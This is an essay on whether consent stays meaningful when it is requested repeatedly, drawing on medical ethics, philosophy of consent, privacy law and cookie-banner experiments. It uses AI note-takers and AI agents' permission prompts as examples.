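# Does Consent to AI Stay Meaningful When It Is Asked for Again and Again?

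## What consent is for, and what repetition could change

By consenting, a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them or exceed another's authority. Doctors, researchers and companies that handle personal data depend on consent, and AI systems that listen to conversations or act for their users have added new occasions to ask for it. Suppose that over breakfast one day a woman visits eight websites and clicks "Accept" on eight cookie banners, the notices that ask whether a site may store tracking files on her device. At ten her doctor asks whether she minds an AI note-taker, a program that listens to the appointment and drafts the medical record, and she says that's fine. In the afternoon she asks an AI agent (a system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages) to reorganise a work folder and book a table for dinner. The agent stops forty times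 to ask for permission, and she presses "Allow" each time.

This scenario is realistic. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomised cookie banners in a field experiment and found that users accept all cookies more than half the time even when the design does not push them to. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, explains that a delegated task, like the dinner booking, breaks up into many sub-actions. Some of these fail and set off fallback attempts, and each attempt may expose different data to different parties. By evening the woman has said yes forty-nine times. Whether her last yes served its purpose as well as her first depends on what consent is for.

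### What makes a yes valid

Consent changes what other people may do. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, the law professors Richards and Hartzog (2019) write that it turns a trespasser into a dinner guest and a battery into a pat on the back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as permission for another person to do a particular thing, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has agreed only to that examination. According to the same entry, a substantial intervention against a competent patient's will is normally impermissible, even if the patient agreed to it repeatedly before changing their mind.

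Bowman, in *Does familiarity breed consent?*, argues that doctors should ask patients they have treated for years to consent again, because a yes given five years ago cannot account for what has changed since. New symptoms or side effects may have appeared, the treatment may have stopped helping, and the patient may feel differently about it.

On the usual account, consent is valid if the person has adequate information and understands it, is competent to decide, and decides free of coercion and manipulation. A patient who says yes to an AI note-taker has not validly consented if she doesn't know that it records sound, is delirious with fever, or has a doctor who hints that refusing will mean worse care.

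It is disputed whether the condition about information requires the person to understand or only to have a fair opportunity to understand, and the answer matters for repeated requests. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, require substantial understanding. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hard case in which a patient is given a simple explanation and could follow it with a little effort, but doesn't try. If a fair opportunity is enough, this patient's consent is valid, and so perhaps is a click on a clear and honest prompt that nobody read. If understanding is necessary, neither is valid. A defender of the opportunity view could still object to the afternoon with the agent, because the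 forty interruptions may not all have given the person a fair opportunity to understand.

The dispute reflects different ideas of what consent is for. One is that consent protects people, because they usually know their own good better than the experts do and care about it more. Another is that consent respects people's autonomy, which better explains why doctors must respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving transfusion. The encyclopedia also discusses rationales based on trust, the prevention of abuse, and non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control. These rationales can lead to different conclusions about a thoughtless yes. It does little to protect the person who gives it, and it hardly expresses their plans. But the standing power to say no may still restrain a doctor or a company, provided that a no has some effect.

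### Authorisation, control and record

A request for consent can serve at least three purposes: authorising an act, giving the person control over what happens, and recording that they agreed. It can serve one without the others, as the note-taker example shows, but people tend to treat them as the same. *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records* reports a list of seven functions of consent by Dickert and colleagues, which puts "control and authorize" under a single heading and lists compliance with regulations separately.

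Authorisation, control and a record of consent can each occur without the others. Suppose the doctor explains the software properly and the patient gladly agrees, but the clinic's system would have recorded the visit anyway, and the doctor forgets to write the answer down. The patient has authorised the recording without controlling it, and there is no record of consent. If the patient instead says no and the doctor switches the program off without noting it, the patient has controlled the recording but has not authorised it, and there is again no record. If a clerk ticks "patient agreed to AI documentation" on every chart before the clinic opens, every chart has a record of consent although no patient has agreed.

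According to Faden and Beauchamp, a person authorises an act by using whatever right or power they hold in the situation to give someone else the right to do it. The person also takes on some responsibility for the result, and must understand that they are doing all this. Going along with a proposal is therefore not enough. A child who submits to a school principal's spanking has not authorised it, and a patient who merely obeys the doctor has not authorised the treatment. An authorisation may cover one carefully described procedure or anything that falls within some general guidelines, so the idea of consent does not require a new yes for every act.

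Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with a second meaning of "informed consent", which they call effective consent: an agreement that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol decides to give a kidney to her identical twin after long thought and detailed talks with the transplant team. She has authorised the operation as fully as anyone could, but her consent is not legally valid because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one. The opposite failure is more common where requests repeat. Health professionals sometimes speak of "consenting the patient", by which they mean getting a signature, which may satisfy every rule without authorising anything.

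A record of consent is usually good evidence that a procedure took place, but weaker evidence of what the person had in mind. Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would close that gap with a new legal standard, "demonstrably informed consent". The party that designs the request would have to produce reliable evidence of actual understanding, and a log of clicks would not be enough.

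Repetition affects the three jobs differently. It doesn't weaken the record, because the log entry for the fortieth "Allow" is as clear as the entry for the first. It need not weaken control either, since control depends on how the system treats a refusal. Authorisation is vulnerable because it depends on the person's state of mind.

### Messages that ask and messages that tell

Disclosures, warnings and permission prompts look alike on a screen but do different things. A disclosure gives people information without requiring a decision, such as a line of text reminding a user that a chatbot is not human. A warning is a disclosure about a danger, meant to change what the person does next. A permission prompt is a message from a device or AI system, which waits for a yes or no before acting. Consent is something the person does, rather than a message, and it can be given by answering a prompt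 or by holding out an arm to a nurse.

These kinds can overlap. A browser page about an expired security certificate, with one button to go back and another to continue, is both a warning and a permission prompt. A yes to a prompt is also not always consent, for instance when a toddler gives it or when someone presses the wrong button.

Professionals have long confused informing people with asking their permission. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) cites a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining the condition and the recommended plan, as if a patient's silence afterwards could count as agreement.

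In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Susser argues that privacy disclosures are valuable even if the consent frameworks around them are not. A notice that people see every day may be useless for getting their permission but still tell them, a journalist or a regulator what a company does with data. So it would be a mistake to judge a reminder by whether anyone agreed to it.

### Habit, habituation and two kinds of fatigue

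Four terms describe what may happen to people who face the same request repeatedly. They are easy to confuse, and one of them has two opposite meanings.

In *Informed consent and routinisation*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm use the term "routinisation" for giving or refusing consent as an unreflective, habitual act. For example, someone who presses "Reject all" on every banner without looking at it has routinised their refusal.

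In psychology, habituation means that a response weakens as a stimulus repeats. It concerns attention more than decision, so a person notices the tenth identical warning less than the first. Habituation alone does not predict which answer they will give. That may depend on which button is larger or nearer to the cursor. A person can also be routinised without being habituated, if they notice the request each time but still answer out of habit.

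Consent fatigue is weariness from too many requests, but the term is used differently across fields. Writers on biobanks, which store tissue and data for research, use it for people who stop consenting when researchers approach them too often. Those who write about the web mean nearly the opposite. UX Magazine's *The illusion of consent* describes tired users who drift from active decisions to passive acceptance. European data protection guidance has a related term, "click fatigue", which can lead people to stop reading the questions, according to Global Compliance News' *EU EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020).

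So fatigue in the biobank sense predicts more refusals, and fatigue in the web sense predicts more acceptances. A report of "consent fatigue" is therefore of little use unless it says which answers became more common. The research on AI agents follows the web usage. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which tests a permission system for agents, three of the sixteen participants said that they read permission prompts carefully, and thirteen said that they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported, but they show a response to fatigue that neither older usage covers, which is to grant a permission so broad that the question never comes back.

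### Richards and Hartzog's three conditions

*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* brings these worries together for digital life. Richards and Hartzog describe the law's ideal as "knowing and voluntary" consent and name three kinds that fall short of it: unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent. They argue that digital consent comes closest to the ideal when requests are infrequent, the possible harms are vivid and easy to imagine, and people have reason to take each choice consciously and seriously.

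Constant repetition breaks the condition of infrequency by definition, but it only strains the other two, vividness and seriousness. The harm can still be vivid when requests are frequent. A patient before the sixth round of chemotherapy knows very well what the treatment does, and a programmer whose agent proposes to delete a database can picture the result even if it is the thirtieth prompt of the day. Seriousness is harder to keep up. When one cookie banner among thousands makes no visible difference to anyone's life, skipping it is a sensible use of time, but skipping many may add up to an outcome the person would never have chosen. Van Schaik and Renaud (2025), in *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum*, examine the same conditions and are pessimistic. They think clearer communication of risks might help with vividness, but fewer requests might take a change in the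 law, and years of giving data away have left users with an inertia that would be hard to reverse.

The conditions work as a scale. According to the article, consent becomes more suspect the further it falls from them. A repeated yes therefore starts under suspicion but is not automatically void, and Richards and Hartzog expressly decline to reject consent as such. Hartzog was blunter in his testimony to a US Senate committee the same year, *Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework in the United States* (Hartzog, 2019). He argued that even under ideal circumstances consent is "far too precious and finite to meaningfully scale", because each company's request may be reasonable alone while the total overwhelms people who have only twenty-four hours in a day. He proposed giving companies firm duties that users cannot waive. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) have since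 extended the diagnosis from privacy to US law at large.

Medicine, where much of the modern practice of consent developed, does not ask patients to consent to everything. Savage, in *Why we must remember where informed consent comes from*, recalls that US regulators revising the health privacy rule in 2002 considered making sick and dying patients consent to every disclosure of their information, but rejected the idea. Patients did not need those requests partly because their doctors, unlike an advertising network, already had a duty to use the information only for their care.

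Richards and Hartzog's theory fits AI agents less well than it fits cookies. They wrote about consumer privacy, where a company usually asks for something it wants for itself. An agent asks about a task the user gave it, often involving the user's own files, so the user has a stronger motive to get the answer right, but also a stronger motive to hurry, because every prompt delays their own work.

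Five questions help to tell whether a practice of repeated consent still does anything for the person who says yes:

- How often does the request come, and does it concern the same act each time or a different one?
- Do people notice it? Eye movements, response times and planted errors can be better evidence here than what people report about themselves.
- Do they understand what they are permitting, at least well enough to be surprised if something else happens?
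- Does a no change anything? If the recording runs on, or the same question returns a minute later, the request gives little control however carefully people read it.
- What does the record prove: that a message appeared, that someone pressed a button, or that a particular person knew what they were agreeing to?

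## Whether a habitual yes is still consent

Asha, Ben and Chloe each run a small business and use the same AI agent for their paperwork. Before the agent sends a file to an outside bookkeeper, it shows the file's name and waits for a yes or no. Each of them has pressed "Yes" fifty times. Before the first request, Asha looked up the bookkeeper, thought about what her invoices reveal about her customers, and decided that the bookkeeper could have them. Ben has never thought about whether the bookkeeper should have his files. Chloe made the same decision as Asha, and the agent's first forty-nine requests to her were for invoices. The fiftieth was for a payroll file with her employees' salaries and bank details, and she pressed "Yes" without noticing the difference.

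The log shows fifty approvals for each of them. Whether those approvals count as consent depends on how much thought consent requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Ploug and Holm's argument

Ploug and Holm start from the premise that consent protects a person's autonomy, meaning the freedom to form and act on one's own reasons without controlling influence from others. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, writes that philosophers explaining consent cite autonomy far more often than any other value.

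Ploug and Holm's next premise is that a request for consent protects autonomy by giving a patient room to reflect on whether the proposed treatment fits her own plans and values. But a routinised answer is by definition unreflective. They conclude that such an answer no longer protects autonomy, even when the patient meets the usual conditions for valid consent by being competent, well informed and free from pressure.

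The argument is weakest where it moves from having room to reflect to actually reflecting. Ben never used any of his fifty chances to think about his invoices, but he still had them, just as a citizen who never votes still has a vote. If the protection lies in having the chance, he was protected all along. Ploug and Holm could answer that a chance does little to protect people once they have learned through repetition to overlook it. *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent* gives an earlier version of the argument, comparing habitual consent to installing software, where agreeing has become one more step on the way to the features people want. It uses the argument as a reason to restrict the use of consent in a health information system, since a request that people answer by rote may not be worth making.

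Ploug and Holm also distinguish routine answers to materially identical requests from routine answers to materially different ones. A chronically ill patient who agrees to the same blood test every month is an example of the first, and a pregnant woman who agrees just as routinely to a series of different blood tests is an example of the second. By their definition Asha, Ben and Chloe have all routinised their consent, but Asha has lost the least. If Asha and Chloe had stopped to reflect, Asha would probably have given the same answer on her fiftieth invoice, whereas Chloe would probably have refused to send the payroll file.

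### What the Danish survey found

To find out whether routinisation happens, Ploug and Holm surveyed Danish internet users, recruited mainly through Facebook. They received 1,372 valid responses, two-thirds of them from women, and the respondents' average age was 29. For each of eight kinds of online service, from banking to dieting websites, respondents said whether they read the terms of use, the privacy policy, and the updates to them.

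Sixty percent of users had not read the terms of use for at least two of the six main kinds of service, and 10 percent had not read them for any. The figures for privacy policies were 59 and 14 percent. Banking and social networking raise different issues, so Ploug and Holm take this as a sign that users give routine answers to materially different requests.

When requests are materially identical, the evidence is that people read updates less than the original terms. The gap was 7.1 percentage points for health websites' terms and 36.5 points for online shops' terms. For privacy policies, it ranged from 4.7 to 19.1 points.

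Between 40 percent of respondents (for health websites) and 72 percent (for installing software) gave as their reason that they had to read such texts too often, that the texts were all the same, or both. Others seemed to have thought about the service, if not its terms. For social networks, 24 percent gave only reasons such as good experience with the provider, a recommendation, or low risk.

The survey measures reading, which is only indirect evidence of habit. Someone who skips a very long contract the first time they see it has no habit yet, and many respondents complained about the length. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that many updates take effect without any click, so people may not have noticed them. They also suspect that some respondents claimed to read more than they did, which would hide some routinisation. Their sample was not representative, but they wanted to know whether routinisation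 occurs, not exactly how common it is.

A later study of Denmark's health portal Sundhed.dk, *Routinisation of informed consent in online health care systems* (2015), found that most users did not fully read the information before they agreed. It too infers habit from the reasons people gave. A more direct test would be to have the same people answer a request many times and then change the request, as happened to Chloe.

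### Habits that carry out a decision

One reply to Ploug and Holm is that a habit can carry out an earlier decision. A driver who once decided always to wear a seat belt does not act less autonomously when she buckles it without thinking on her thousandth trip. Asha's fifty yeses likewise carry out an earlier decision. Ploug and Holm concede part of the point. The respondents who relied on good experience or a recommendation may have reflected before they chose not to read, and Ploug and Holm call this a potentially less severe degree of routinisation.

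A decision covers only what the person considered, but the habit it creates can extend to other requests. Chloe made the same careful decision as Asha and formed the same habit, and nothing distinguished the two women until the fiftieth request. Asha might well have pressed "Yes" to a payroll file too. Her consent to sending invoices still stands, but an earlier decision supports later yeses only while the request stays the same, and a person answering out of habit does not check whether it has changed.

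Ben has no earlier decision to carry out, so this reply does not help him. Ploug and Holm later proposed "meta consent", which lets people choose in advance how researchers should ask for their consent. The proposal can be read as an attempt to get everyone to think at the start, as Asha did.

### Consent as something communicated

Other philosophers reject the premise about autonomy. Manson and O'Neill (2007), quoted in Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), argue that informed consent permits limited actions that would otherwise breach someone's bodily integrity, liberty or privacy, and is "certainly not primarily, a way of exercising individual autonomy". If the purpose of consent is to waive a right, a yes given without much reflection could still waive it, provided that the other party receives that yes. Dougherty's *Yes Means Yes* (2015) likewise treats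 consent as something people must communicate, partly so that they can hold one another publicly accountable.

Defenders of this view still think Ben's state of mind matters. Dougherty thinks that consent must be intentional. Manson (2016) argues in *Permissive consent* that it requires a decision, although a person may decide on a whim. So Ben consents if he presses "Yes" meaning to let the agent send the file, however little thought he gives it. He does not consent if he presses the button before registering that there is a request. Chloe's yes has a different problem, which is its scope. She meant to release an invoice, so on this view she did not permit the agent to send the payroll file.

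Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is just an attitude, which can exist without anyone communicating it. On their theory, Asha may have consented before she pressed anything, and her clicks merely communicated that consent to the agent. Ben consented only if he had this attitude, which Alexander elsewhere describes as mentally accepting that someone else may cross a boundary. It is doubtful that Ben accepted something he never considered. Chloe had no such attitude towards sending the payroll file.

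Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the strongest defence of treating a thoughtless yes as consent. In Bolinger's example, Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that would improve his life but is not strictly necessary. If Beth's permission depended on Arnold's hidden intention, even a signed form could not assure her that she had it. She might reasonably refuse, and Arnold would lose an operation he wants. Bolinger therefore argues that communicating consent is normally enough to give it, just as an insincere promise still binds the person who makes it. Someone who tells a flatmate to feel free to borrow the car has given permission, even if they spoke without much thought and didn't intend to give it.

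On Bolinger's account, Ben's approvals can be as good as Asha's. Chloe may even have permitted the agent to send the payroll file, if the prompt named it clearly. But Bolinger requires that people generally know what the signal means and be able to avoid giving it without undue burden. The signal creates no permission if the recipient's best evidence undermines it. If a mistake would seriously harm the person giving consent, the recipient may have to seek a clearer signal.

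These limits matter when requests repeat. Suppose the agent's developer can see that Chloe answers every prompt within half a second, whatever the file. Her speed is evidence that her answer does not depend on the question, and the developer could easily ask her to confirm the payroll file separately. For both reasons, the developer could no longer rely on her click. Bolinger, who is not writing about software, also observes that a signal weakens when people often send it without the matching intention. A developer who prompts people until they answer without meaning it would be weakening the signal the developer wants to rely on.

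### How little a person must understand

Millum and Bromwich think consent requires very little understanding. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, but she does not have to understand the risks. In their example, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, joins an early vaccine trial after his oncologist carefully explains it. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him, and he replies that it must be safe because she is a doctor. On their account, this misunderstanding does not make his consent invalid. His consent would be invalid if the oncologist had withheld a known risk that was likely to matter to him, because she would have been controlling his decision.

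A practical consideration favours requiring little understanding for consent. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, notes that patients and research participants regularly fail to understand basic facts that doctors and researchers have disclosed to them. If consent required them to understand those facts, malpractice would be widespread.

By this standard, Ben probably consents. He knows that pressing "Yes" permits the agent to send an invoice to the bookkeeper, and that he could press "No". He doesn't need to have thought about what might go wrong, as long as the developer has disclosed what it should.

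Chloe's case resembles one that Millum and Bromwich call Big Needle. Vincent agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle used for blood tests, but the doctor means a much wider one. His consent covers the wide needle if he understood her to mean any medical needle. If he understood her to mean only the thin kind, they have failed to communicate and his consent is invalid. Likewise, Chloe's yes covers the payroll file if she took the fiftieth prompt to be about "another work file". It does not if she took the prompt to be about "another invoice", which is more likely after forty-nine invoices.

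So even a thin requirement can fail through habit, because a person who has stopped looking at requests may no longer know what they are about. Millum and Bromwich add that someone can act permissibly on invalid consent if they had no reason to suspect a problem. The invalidity still matters when the effects can be reversed. The bookkeeper might have done nothing wrong in opening Chloe's payroll file, but Chloe would have grounds to ask for it to be deleted.

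Their minimal standard also covers only one function of consent. They accept that medical consent procedures can protect people's interests and help them make better decisions, and that people may need to understand more for those purposes. Ben's fifty approvals could therefore be valid and still do little to help him choose well.

### Trust in place of information

People sometimes agree because they trust the person asking. *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation* uses interviews and observation to describe women who gave their placentas to a study. Many had not read the information before they signed the consent form. One said she didn't bother with "all that ethical stuff" because she trusted the researchers to treat the placenta properly. The donors also trusted ethical guidelines to protect them.

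This is a reason for saying yes, and it could be a good one. Someone with no training in toxicology may be better at judging a researcher's honesty than at judging a description of the research. If Ben approves the requests because a friend who knows the bookkeeper well recommended the service, he has a better reason for saying yes than anyone could tell from the log. Ploug and Holm's survey allows for this by separating respondents who relied on a recommendation from those who were tired of reading.

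But the interviews show only that people do consent on trust, not that they should. The study also suggests that the trust came partly from meeting the researcher face to face, which an agent's prompt doesn't allow. Some people also say yes without reading and without having decided to trust anyone. Ben, as described, has never considered the question. Chloe may trust the agent with her invoices, but she would have to trust it much more broadly for that trust to cover whatever file it proposes to send. If she did, the fifty prompts would serve little purpose, and she might as well tell it once to use its judgement.

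### Requiring proof of understanding

Frischmann and Rajtmajer take nearly the opposite view from Bolinger. They think a click should count as consent, and change anyone's rights, only if the person meant it and understood the important terms. In their view, existing consent mechanisms in privacy law rarely meet this test, and the surveillance economy rests on "countless legal lies". On their theory, Asha consents and Ben, who has never considered the terms, probably does not. Chloe does not consent to sending the payroll file. Asha might still fail their proposed legal standard, demonstrably informed consent, because she did her thinking away from the screen and the developer has no evidence of it.

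In an earlier version of the proposal, *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (2025), Frischmann and Vardi already argued that repeated dealings with digital contracts train people to click on cue and make them more predictable. They would abolish one-click contracts and deliberately slow people down. Nancy Kim explains in her 2026 Jotwell review that companies would have a duty to teach people their terms, instead of relying on people's duty to read terms that the companies designed to go unread.

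Frischmann, Rajtmajer and colleagues tested the idea in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026). They asked 293 American parents of young children to review a children's app's privacy policy in one of six formats, then take a six-question quiz. Parents who answered at least five correctly counted as having shown that they understood the policy.

Only 17.4 percent of those who saw the policy as plain text reached that mark, although 81.5 percent of that group felt they understood the terms. Their median reading time was ten seconds. Of the parents who also saw a timed, illustrated slide summary, 41.7 percent passed. Of those who saw the policy divided into highlighted sections and had to spend a minimum time on each, 30.6 percent passed.

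In three of the formats, parents could agree to the policy whatever their quiz score. Of those who passed, 96.9 percent agreed, as did 97.3 percent of those who failed. This is good evidence that agreeing to a policy is almost no sign of understanding it, at least when the choice is hypothetical, as it was here. It does not show that better understanding would have changed anyone's answer, since parents who passed agreed about as often as those who failed.

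The evidence that the new formats help is weaker. Average scores did not differ reliably between the six groups, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only one pair of groups differed reliably in how many parents passed. Three formats offered a second review and another attempt to people who failed the quiz. Of the 113 who retook it, 75 improved their score but only 29 passed. The questions were the same both times, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the quiz.

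The experiment took place in a single session, so it cannot show how well such checks would work on the fiftieth request. The median reading time for the format with timed sections was 55 seconds. At that rate, fifty requests would take about 46 minutes, not counting the quizzes. People might also learn to pass a familiar quiz by habit. Checks would be easier to justify when the request is new or has changed. Asha and Ben would then get one before their first invoice, and Chloe would get another before the agent sent her payroll file.

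## Cookie banners

People see nearly the same question in cookie banners on one website after another, for years, whereas the parents in Frischmann and Rajtmajer's experiment judged one privacy policy on one day. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, more than 60 percent of popular websites in Europe showed a cookie banner, according to Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) in *(Un)informed Consent*. Few other requests for consent reach so many people so often, and researchers have run large field experiments on cookie banners.

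### Why the banners exist

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device and can read on later visits. Some cookies keep items in a shopping basket while the visitor browses. Others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many sites.

Cookie banners result from two EU laws. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, adopted in 2002 and tightened in 2009, forbids storing information on someone's device, or reading what is already there, without that person's consent. It exempts whatever is strictly necessary to provide a service the person asked for, so a site that only remembers shopping baskets needs no banner. The GDPR defines consent. As Guggenberger quotes it in *Consent as Friction*, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. In 2019 the EU's Court of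 Justice held, in a case about the online lottery company Planet49, that a box ticked in advance does not count. Visitors therefore have to do something before a site may track them, so sites show them a banner with a button to click.

The requirement that consent be specific increases the number of requests. Solove points out in *Murky Consent* that the GDPR requires consent to each type of data processing, so a single organisation may need several consents from the same person.

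Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires a site that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. This protects people who never agreed, by putting the burden of proof on the company. But it also encourages sites to rely on the evidence that is easiest to record. A site can log the time, the version of the banner and the button the visitor pressed, but it has no simple way to log what the visitor understood. A visitor who refuses or ignores the banner gives the site no consent to rely on, and a site that tracks nobody has no consent to prove. Sites therefore have a reason to make accepting easy and to keep asking anyone who has not yet accepted.

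A click or a ticked box does not conclusively prove consent in law. In 2020 the Court of Justice considered Orange Romania phone contracts stating that customers had agreed to let the company keep copies of their identity documents. The court held that such a contract does not demonstrate valid consent if the company ticked the box before the customer signed. At the end of 2021, French regulators fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

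Some consent records are false. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, examined European websites whose banners used the advertising industry's standard format for storing consent. They found 141 sites that recorded a yes before the visitor had made any choice, and 27 that recorded a yes after the visitor had explicitly refused. The companies behind those 27 sites could have used the records as evidence that these visitors had consented.

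### What layout does to the answer

Utz and colleagues ran three experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors interacted more with a notice at the lower left of the screen than with the same notice elsewhere. More of them agreed to tracking when the notice offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category of cookie, or each company, separately. Highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect. Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1 percent of visitors would actively agree to third-party tracking if websites followed the GDPR's principle of data protection by default, asking about each purpose separately and leaving every box unticked.

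Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected the designs of 680 consent pop-ups from popular British websites. Only 11.8 percent met the minimum conditions the researchers derived from European law. The researchers then used a browser extension to show the most common designs to 40 people as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up was a small banner or blocked the whole page made no difference. The sample was small, but each person answered many pop-ups, and the effect of removing the button is large enough to be credible.

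Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, who found that people accept all cookies more than half the time, also replaced the banners people saw in their ordinary browsing. Putting an option behind an extra click moved people towards options that were easier to select. Many participants dismissed banners without choosing anything, and a survey showed widespread confusion about what dismissing a banner does.

Acceptance was below 0.1 percent in one of these studies and above 50 percent in another, though neither banner hid the option to refuse. The difference probably comes largely from how much work each design requires. Visitors shown empty boxes have to tick them one by one to agree, and can ignore the notice instead, while those shown two equally prominent buttons can agree as easily as refuse. Even when the worst tricks are removed, someone still has to decide which answer takes the least effort, so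 neither figure should be read as the share of people who really want tracking.

### What repetition does on its own

These three experiments are good evidence about layout because they randomised it. They don't show how much of the acceptance comes from repetition, since the number of banners each person had already seen was not randomised. All participants had presumably seen hundreds before.

In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying details such as the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. Polite requests got less agreement, contrary to what research in social psychology had suggested. People agreed more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which most of them had clicked through many times to get a program to run. More than half answered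 within eight seconds, too quickly to have read the whole message.

Böhme and Köpsell concluded that licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. This is evidence for routinisation, even among people who cared enough about privacy to install a tool for it. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not randomise how many licence agreements users had seen before, and a dialog that looks like a licence agreement may also suggest that the program will not work unless they accept. To separate habit from this effect of the design, a researcher would have to keep a fair layout constant and vary the number of requests at random. Researchers who study computer warnings have come closer to doing this than those who study cookies.

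Repeated requests can also produce a yes from someone who still pays attention to each one. Suppose Dana has a 90 percent chance of refusing tracking each time she is asked, and accepts only when she is in a hurry. A site saves a yes for a year but asks again every week after a no. The chance that she refuses all 52 requests is 0.9^52, or about 0.4 percent. The site is therefore almost certain to record Dana's consent within a year, even if its banner is clear and she never gets tired of refusing. This calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the previous ones. Someone with a firm policy of refusing would keep refusing, while someone worn down by the requests might accept sooner than Dana.

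This imbalance arises because a yes ends the questions, while a no may only postpone them. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a site often has to store the refusal itself in a cookie. A person who regularly deletes cookies to protect their privacy therefore deletes the refusals too, and gets asked more often than someone who doesn't.

Dana can withdraw her consent, and Article 7(3) of the GDPR requires withdrawing to be as easy as agreeing. But she first has to remember that she agreed. Even after she withdraws, the earlier tracking based on her one hurried click remains lawful.

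### Weaker consent, or more expensive consent

Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, and that attempts to make it real are futile because short notices leave out what matters and people don't read long ones. Governments could instead decide in advance which uses of data are allowed, but he thinks this would control people's lives too much, when some people are glad to trade their data for a discount or a free service.

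His solution is to keep consent but limit what it permits. Under "murky consent", a click would give a company only a weak and restricted licence to use data, which a regulator or court could later hold invalid. The company would have a duty to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid unreasonable risks. Dana's click might then permit a site to show her advertisements for shoes, but it would not protect the site if it sold an insurer a record of her visits to a clinic's website. The proposal makes careless consent less dangerous, but it would not by itself reduce the number of banners, and a company that cannot rely on one click might even ask for more clicks.

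In *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, Corren (2023) argues that asking for consent moves several burdens from companies to individuals, who must collect and process information, make the decision, and bear the consequences if it turns out badly. She calls this "command-and-consent" regulation, in which the regulator prescribes how a company must ask but largely lets the individual decide what the company may do. Officials routinely estimate what a new rule will cost businesses, and Corren proposes that they estimate the burden on consumers in the same way. By that measure, a banner that takes three seconds would impose a large total burden, because so many people have to deal with so many banners.

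Her account also covers companies that later use a person's consent to defend themselves. American courts have heard several such cases. In *Smith v. Facebook*, people sued the company for collecting data about their visits to cancer and other health websites. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2018 because they had accepted Facebook's terms, which disclosed that it tracked people on other sites. In *Calhoun v. Google*, users of the Chrome browser had chosen not to link it to their Google accounts, but said that it sent Google their data anyway. The trial court accepted Google's defence that they had consented. The appeals court revived the case in 2024, ruling that the judge should have asked whether a reasonable user reading the terms would think they were agreeing to the data collection.

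These cases concerned terms and policies rather than cookie banners, and the second shows that the defence can fail. But in both, the legal question was what a reasonable reader would have understood, so the companies did not need to prove that the people suing them had read anything. The European duty of proof is stricter because it requires evidence about the particular person, although in practice that evidence is usually a click.

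Guggenberger agrees that consent requirements do not give users much control, but defends them because he thinks they can make harmful business models unprofitable. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not rely on its terms of service to justify collecting personal data for targeted advertising. If Meta relies on consent instead, it has to offer an equivalent service that uses less data, for a small fee at most. It also has to let people withdraw consent at any time, and ask again before using the data for a new purpose. Guggenberger thinks these duties hinder targeted advertising and may persuade companies to switch to contextual advertising, which depends on the page someone is reading rather than on who they are.

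His best evidence comes from the United States, where Illinois and Texas require companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as the geometry of a face, and several leading technology companies have refrained from launching facial recognition products. Meta's response in Europe gives his theory less support. In November 2023 the company began offering Europeans a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription, and in 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million over that offer.

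Cookie banners also show how friction can fall on users when it should fall on companies. A website can install a ready-made consent tool once and use it to ask every visitor for consent at almost no further cost. The banner barely slows the company down, but visitors face another one on the next site. Guggenberger's argument therefore supports rules that make consent costly for companies to obtain and keep, not rules that make people click more often.

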